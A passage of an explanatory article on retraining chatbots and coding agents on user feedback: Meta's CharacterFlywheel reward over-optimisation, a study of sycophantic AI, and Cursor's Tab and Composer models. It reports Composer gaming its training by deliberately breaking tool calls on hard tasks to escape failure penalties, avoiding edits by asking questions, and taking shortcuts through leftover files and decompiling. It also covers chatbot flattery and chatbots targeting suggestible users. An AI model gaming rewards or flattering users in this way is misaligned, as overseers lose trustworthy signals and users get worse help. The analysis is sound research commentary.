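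The simulations also leave out what happens outside the conversation. A real person might regret the advice a week later, complain, or tell a friend who warns them off the product. But most of these reactions come too late to affect a system that learns from ratings given on the spot, so omitting them is probably less unrealistic than it seems.

The researchers didn't test this on real people because that would have meant giving harmful advice to those most likely to follow it. A chatbot company could realistically look for targeting directly, without giving anyone bad advice, by comparing how its model answers the same question when the user's stored profile changes.

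### Why Meta kept user signals out of direct training

Another team at Meta tried several user signals and decided not to train on them directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight by April 2025.

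Conversations with each version of the chat model supplied data for the next. Trained annotators compared pairs of answers and chose the more engaging one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The team then used the reward model to train a new chat model and ran a week-long A/B test. A version trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on prompts from earlier models.

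Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of September's comparisons of existing conversations, but on 57% of those collected in October. For comparisons made during live chats, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than chance.

The team trained further models to predict users' own behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. It found four faults that made these predictions easy to exploit:

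- People seldom rate a clarifying question and wait for the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-up prefers long answers to useful questions.
- They often rate the last message, where flattery and good wishes are common. This is the same pattern that taught Meta's other chatbot to say goodbye.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the model can predict ratings from the topic without judging the answer.
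- A rating may reflect the mood of the earlier conversation more than the message it is attached to.

The third fault is easy to miss because it makes the predictions look better. Suppose 4% of romantic messages and 1% of image requests get a thumbs-up. A model that only recognises romance will predict ratings well across all messages, but it can't rank two answers to the same image request. If a chatbot trains on that model's scores, the easiest way to raise them may be to make conversations more romantic.

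Because of these faults and the failure of the project's twelfth version, Nie and colleagues used only two of these predictions, whether the user would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and only as additional scores for choosing which of several generated answers to include as training examples. This still pushes the model towards what users react to, but the team can inspect the chosen answers, and the annotators' preferences count for more. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model keeps generating new answers in response to the score and can find the score's weaknesses.

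### Version 12

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure of version 12 to over-optimisation against a reward model. Before each release, the team calculated a *win rate*, the share of prompts for which a reward model rated the new version's answer above the old one's. Successful versions typically had win rates of 50% to 65%. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from staff and hired testers. In the A/B test, the share of people using the chatbots hardly changed (+0.05%), and engagement per active user, which Meta calls depth, fell by 2.9%.

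The report is inconsistent about what the two win rates are. The main text describes them as results on two kinds of traffic, while the chart's caption describes two reward models, one trained on each. The reasoning behind the alarm is the same either way. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and a chatbot trained against it for long enough will produce answers that the model scores too highly. A reward model trained on different data, or applied to different conversations, is unlikely to overrate the same answers. If the two measures rise together, the improvement is probably real, but if one rises while the other falls, the chatbot is probably exploiting a fault in the measure that rose.

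Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team later adjusted its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it. When the team hid emojis from the reward model, the average number per message still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Those conversations came from previous versions of the chatbot, so a habit acquired in one version could pass to the next through its training prompts even after it was no longer rewarded.

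After version 12, Nie and colleagues began treating a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. They also capped the win rate at 65% and recommend aiming for 60%. The cap works like stopping training before the peak of an over-optimisation curve, except that the team estimates its position on the curve from how strongly the reward model favours the new version instead of from how far training has changed the chatbot. The team can make this estimate before releasing the version to users.

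The team chose the 65% limit after seeing the results, based on one clear failure among eight releases. Versions 13 to 15 stayed under the limit and engagement rose again, but the changes to guidelines and data, and the restriction on user signals, may partly explain the rise. A fixed limit would also reject a version that exceeded it through real improvement. The gap between the two measures is more informative, but it can't reveal a fault that both share, such as rewarding flattery because annotators and users both like it.

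Engagement remained the goal throughout. Version 12 counted as a failure because people used it less, and the new limits are meant to keep engagement rising. If version 12's behavior had led people to talk to the characters for longer, it would have counted as a success in the A/B test.

The depth measure counts only people who used the product during the test week, so it can rise because light users have left. Meta also tracks breadth, roughly how regularly people use the chatbots, which would fall in that case and expose the problem.

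Nie and colleagues monitored many features of the chatbot's answers, including length, unnecessary refusals and moralising, but their published list doesn't include sycophancy or any measure of whether users were better off. Between the first and last versions, the share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. They count both changes as improvements. That may well be right, since few people like being lectured, but a chatbot becoming more sycophantic would show the same two trends.

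### Why flattery earns good ratings

The GPT-4o episode suggests that people like sycophantic answers, and the simulations assume that some do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than the advisers did, even when it involved deception or breaking the law. The 49% is relative, so if the advisers endorsed 40 of 100 such accounts, the models would endorse about 60.

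Some of the comparison used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. When readers had blamed the poster, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time, according to KIOS's *AI's a suck up*. The models' disagreement with human opinion is partly a result of the researchers' choice to use posts that readers had condemned. Strangers on Reddit may also be harsher than a friend would be. But models that shared the readers' view would have sided with these posters far less often.

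The study then measured the effects in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an affirming chatbot or one that didn't simply affirm them. KIOS reports that after a single conversation, those with the affirming chatbot became 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. People also trusted the affirming chatbot more and preferred it.

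Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these preferences, and they measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not how their relationships turned out. But their study provides evidence that the ratings themselves are biased in a harmful direction. At Meta, hearts rewarded cheerfulness and goodbyes, which are mostly a nuisance. In this study, the answers that people preferred made them less willing to repair a quarrel, and the other person in the quarrel can't rate those answers.

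The figures describe fairly old models, most of which developers have since replaced. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had released a preprint under the same title the previous October, and GPT-4o was among the models tested. The problem was not limited to OpenAI, because even the least sycophantic of the 11 models endorsed users far more often than people did, as The Decoder notes. Some developers now test for sycophancy before release, so the rates for models in late 2026 could be quite different.

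The incentive to flatter users is less likely to have changed. If people prefer to hear that they are right, a company that makes its chatbot franker should expect worse ratings in a short A/B test, even if the advice is better. After April 2025, OpenAI promised to hold back a model that behaves badly even when users like it. Reducing sycophancy may also require a company to release a model that users like less.

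## Coding models retrained within hours on users' behaviour, since 2025

Programming is well suited to training on users' behaviour because programmers often learn within minutes that code doesn't run, whereas someone who takes a chatbot's bad advice may never trace any resulting problems back to it. Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, has described two systems trained this way. One suggests the next few edits as a person types, and the other carries out whole tasks.

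### When Tab should show a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it in grey, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

Wrong suggestions distract people, so the system also has to recognise when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival, used a separate filter in 2022, which scored each suggestion on 11 features and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor built the decision into the reward. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

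0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows suggestions above that threshold and withholds the rest. More generally, if the reward is a for an accepted suggestion and −b for a rejected one, the threshold is b / (a + b). Increasing the penalty for a rejection to 0.75 would raise the threshold to 50%.

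Rewarding the acceptance rate would work badly, because the model could reach 100% by showing a single obvious suggestion each day. Under Cursor's reward, a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted is worth showing even if it lowers the rate.

To train the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, the family that includes the REINFORCE algorithm in YouTube's recommender:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log π(suggestion | code))

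The formula holds only for on-policy data, which is why Cursor releases new versions so often.

Cursor reports that its new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but are interrupted by fewer that they reject. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

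These are the company's own figures, and Jain doesn't report how Cursor made the comparison or how much accepted code people later deleted. The simplified reward would favour trivial suggestions. A variable-name completion that 90% of people accept would earn 0.65 on average, while a useful ten-line function that 30% accept would earn 0.05. Cursor's real reward depends partly on the size of the suggestion, but the company hasn't published the formula.

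Developers must also decide when a suggestion counts as rejected. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it, the system still treats it as rejected in training.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

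Composer is Cursor's *agent*, a model that works through a task by reading files, editing code and running commands. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its main training in simulated coding environments. A company can copy a programmer's computer fairly faithfully, but simulating the programmer is much harder. Even the copied computer can fall short, and in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor explains that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

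*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains Composer on its interactions with real users. The editor records how people respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights and runs a set of tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the new version shows no significant decline, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data are on-policy, meaning they come from the same version of the model that is being trained.

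Cursor hasn't published the full reward. To judge other changes to its agent, it has a language model read each user's reply. A request for the next feature suggests the agent did its job, while a pasted error report suggests it didn't. The company also tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals, according to ZenML.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these changes:

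| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

If the percentages are relative, the number of edits that stayed would rise from, for example, 80 in 100 to about 82, and the number of users who complained would fall from 10 in 100 to 9.7. The post gives no sample size, duration or margin of error. Part of the drop in complaints might also come from faster answers rather than better code.

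The test shares a weakness with OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o. If the reward includes kept edits and complaints, as seems likely, the results mainly confirm that training improved the measures Cursor trained on. That is useful to know, because training on a noisy live signal might have produced no improvement, but it is weak evidence that programmers got more done.

### Broken calls that escaped the penalty

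Composer reads files and runs commands through *tool calls*, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

Suppose Composer gets 100 routine tasks and 100 hard ones, and can complete 90% of the routine tasks and 20% of the hard ones. It earns 1 for each success and −1 for each failure, and a broken call ends the task.

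| | Attempts every task | Breaks a call on every hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 110 | 90 |
| Examples that reach training | 200 | 100 |
| Success rate in those examples | 55% | 90% |
| Average reward in those examples | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Users get 20 fewer completed tasks, while the training data show a large improvement.

The model could have learned to break calls without planning to, although Jackson and colleagues write that it did so deliberately. An honest attempt at a hard task receives an average reward of −0.6, so training makes such attempts less likely and raises the combined probability of all other outputs. Those outputs include broken calls, which training never penalizes because they are missing from the training data. On routine tasks, honest attempts receive a positive reward, so they become more likely and broken calls become less likely. The habit therefore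 develops only on tasks where the model usually fails.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. This works only if the penalty is large enough. If a broken call gets −1, the same as a failure, the model does better by honestly attempting a hard task, which has an expected reward of −0.6. If a broken call gets only −0.5, the model still does better by breaking the call. Cursor doesn't explain in the post how it noticed the behaviour.

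Composer's own output determined which examples were discarded, so training could exploit an ordinary data-cleaning rule. The learner had no such influence over which MSN records Microsoft's engineers deliberately damaged in their test. Discarding attempts that exceed a maximum length creates a risk similar to Composer's. The Composer 2 report cites one team that found this made outputs grow too quickly, perhaps because a model that exceeded the limit avoided any penalty. Cursor saw no benefit from the practice in small tests and keeps overlong attempts in its data.

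Keeping failures in the data may still teach the model little about them. When Composer makes hundreds of calls in a task, one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more targeted method for a later model. Engineers insert a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and see how it changes the model's probabilities for its next words. They then train the model to give similar probabilities without the hint.

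### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but there the effect is intended, because the programmer just carries on typing. Someone who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug after answering its question. With rewards for good edits as well as penalties for bad ones, Composer would keep making the edits it was confident about. However, Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply.

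They don't describe the quirk, but a reward that only penalised bad edits would have this effect. Suppose an edit that the user removes costs 1, and a kept edit and a question both earn 0. An edit with a 90% chance of being kept then earns −0.1 on average, so even here a question is better. For 100 requests, the results might be:

| | Edits made | Edits kept | Share of edits kept | Total reward |
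|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits on every request | 100 | 70 | 70% | −30 |
| Edits on the 40 safest requests | 40 | 38 | 95% | −2 |
| Always asks a question | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the middle row, the share of edits kept rises from 70% to 95% while the number of useful edits falls by almost half. If the A/B test measures lasting edits as a share of the edits made, a model could raise that share by avoiding difficult work. Cursor would also need to report the number of edits to rule this out.

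Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it, but hasn't published the change. One possibility is a fixed penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.3, asking would give a higher expected reward only when an edit had less than a 70% chance of being kept. But a fixed penalty would also discourage necessary questions, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. The tests for Composer 2 include one set of ambiguous requests and another of questions that the model should answer without changing the code.

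### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, because every step between the user's action and the reward can contain a fault. But they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that exploits a fault gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack in effect produces a bug report.

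This argument is convincing when failures are quick and obvious. If Composer reports that it has fixed a program that still crashes, the user will probably paste in the new error message, and Composer usually gets such feedback within an hour. A fixed benchmark can't detect a fault that its designers didn't anticipate.

The argument also assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want". If it does, raising the reward improves the model by definition. But reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want, so the argument assumes that the problem doesn't exist. Composer's broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance had no effect on training because Cursor was discarding those examples.

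Cursor's two cases don't clearly support the claim either. Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the excess questions, and they don't mention complaints. A single question is easy to answer and looks conscientious. The problem was visible in a statistic about all users, and engineers had to be watching it to notice.

User feedback is less likely to expose a bad edit when the harm comes later. Suppose a payment program sometimes fails, and Composer hides the error message without fixing the cause. With the message gone, the user keeps the edit and moves on to the next feature, and both actions count as success. If customers discover the fault a month later, Cursor could already have released about 140 newer versions. As with late conversions in advertising, the outcome arrives after the system has learned from misleading feedback.

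Other harm produces no negative feedback at all. Many people can't recognise a security hole in code, and someone who gives up on a task may not send a dissatisfied message. Repeated use is also ambiguous. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the researcher Quentin Anthony, who took part in a study of developers using AI tools, compares such a tool to a button that people are tempted to keep pressing because it might solve a problem in one go. He makes this comparison even though he was himself faster with AI.

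An update can harm a small group of users even as the average improves. Suppose 1% of users write in an uncommon programming language, and an update cuts the share of the model's edits they keep from 80% to 60%. If everyone else's share rises from 80% to 80.5%, the overall share still rises to 80.3%. CursorBench might not show the decline either, because its tasks come from Cursor's own engineers. A model can also learn to treat such a group differently, as the simulated chatbots did with suggestible users. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. This would make a local problem easier to see in that organisation's data, but fewer people would be in a position to notice it.

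Developers can also detect reward hacking in simulated training, without any users. In some of its artificial training tasks, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features that had been deleted from a program. In one case it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library. Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring tools. While training Composer 2, its engineers also noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to discourage such habits. Nobody knows how many hacks went unnoticed in simulated training or in training on real use, so these cases can't show which exposes more.

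### Cognition's reward for single answers

Cognition, which makes the rival Windsurf editor, took a different approach with a model that looks for bugs in recent code changes. Cognition and a partner, Applied Compute, trained the model in a sandbox on past changes whose bugs were already known (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing SWE-Check*). Users influenced the reward's design, but the companies didn't retrain the model directly on users' reactions.

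The team wanted to raise a score for the model's performance across all changes. It averages precision, P (here the share of reported bugs that are real), and recall, R (the share of real bugs reported), over many changes and combines them as

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a smaller β (beta) gives more importance to precision. An early version used a β of 1, and colleagues who tried it complained of false alarms on harmless changes, so the team lowered β to 0.5. This is some support for Cursor's argument, since people using the tool exposed a fault in its target. But they were colleagues testing the product, who are more likely than ordinary customers to report what is wrong.

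Training needs a reward for each separate answer, and averaging F over answers gives the wrong result. With β at 1, an answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 has an F of 0.33, and so does one with the figures reversed. Their average precision and recall are both 0.6, which gives an F of 0.6. Feng and colleagues therefore replace F with a straight-line approximation around the model's starting performance. Averages of a linear formula do add up correctly. The reward for each answer became

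½P + R

The slopes of F explain why recall counts for twice as much as precision, even though the team had just decided to emphasise precision. The weight on precision divided by the weight on recall should be (R / βP)², so a ratio of one half fits a model whose recall starts at about 35% of its precision. Such a model can raise F more easily by finding more bugs than by improving its precision.

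The right weights change as the model improves. The table shows what happens if it gives up 0.05 of precision to gain 0.05 of recall, at two invented stages of training:

| | Precision | Recall | Change in reward | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.60 to 0.55 | 0.21 to 0.26 | +0.025 | 0.44 to 0.45 |
| After recall has caught up | 0.60 to 0.55 | 0.60 to 0.65 | +0.025 | 0.60 to 0.57 |

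Both trades raise the reward by the same amount, but the second makes the model worse by the team's own measure. Feng and colleagues report that the slopes didn't change drastically in their runs, and suggest recalculating the weights if they do. Tab's simplified reward doesn't need this correction, because its 25% threshold stays the same however good the model becomes.

The team based the reward's penalty for slowness on how long people using an early internal version waited before switching away. The penalty for a given delay depended on the share of users who would have left by then. When training included this penalty from the start, the model tended to become very fast and miss real bugs. The team got better results by training for accuracy first and adding the penalty later.

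Cognition reports that the finished model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on held-out tasks from the same source as its training data. On bugs from Cognition's own code, it still trailed by 0.29 in F, down from 0.49, so a good part of its skill didn't carry over.

### Later models and outside tests

It is unclear how much Cursor has used live retraining since March 2026. Its announcement of Composer 2.5 in May doesn't mention the method. SpaceX bought the company in August (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model trained on trillions of tokens of data from the editor, including data on how developers work with agents, but the model's reinforcement learning used constructed environments.

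Outsiders have tested the resulting models more than the training method. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports measurements by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, in which Composer 2.5 took an average of 6.7 minutes per task and its fast version cost $0.44, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. These results suggest that Composer is competitive, but they can't show how much live feedback contributed compared with its other training.

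CursorBench cannot replace an outside test. The research group Epoch AI publishes CursorBench results, but takes them from Cursor's own leaderboard. Cursor also disclosed that Grok 4.5 had an unfair advantage on the benchmark because its training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. The company left Grok 4.5's score out of its announcement and removed the data for future models. If the same accident happened in a live retraining cycle, it would weaken one of the checks that each new version must pass before release.

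A fairer test would randomly assign programmers to versions with and without live training. Weeks later, reviewers would inspect the code without knowing which version was used. Users' ratings could provide further evidence if they weren't used to compute the reward. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) proposes PULSE, a method that needs fewer ratings because it combines them with a model's predictions of user satisfaction.

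Longer tasks will make the five-hour cycle harder to maintain. Cursor weighted the training of Grok 4.7 towards problems that take many hours. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give less frequent but more informative feedback on long tasks, because they will judge a finished piece of work. But if a task takes eight hours, Cursor could replace the model that started it before the user sees the result.
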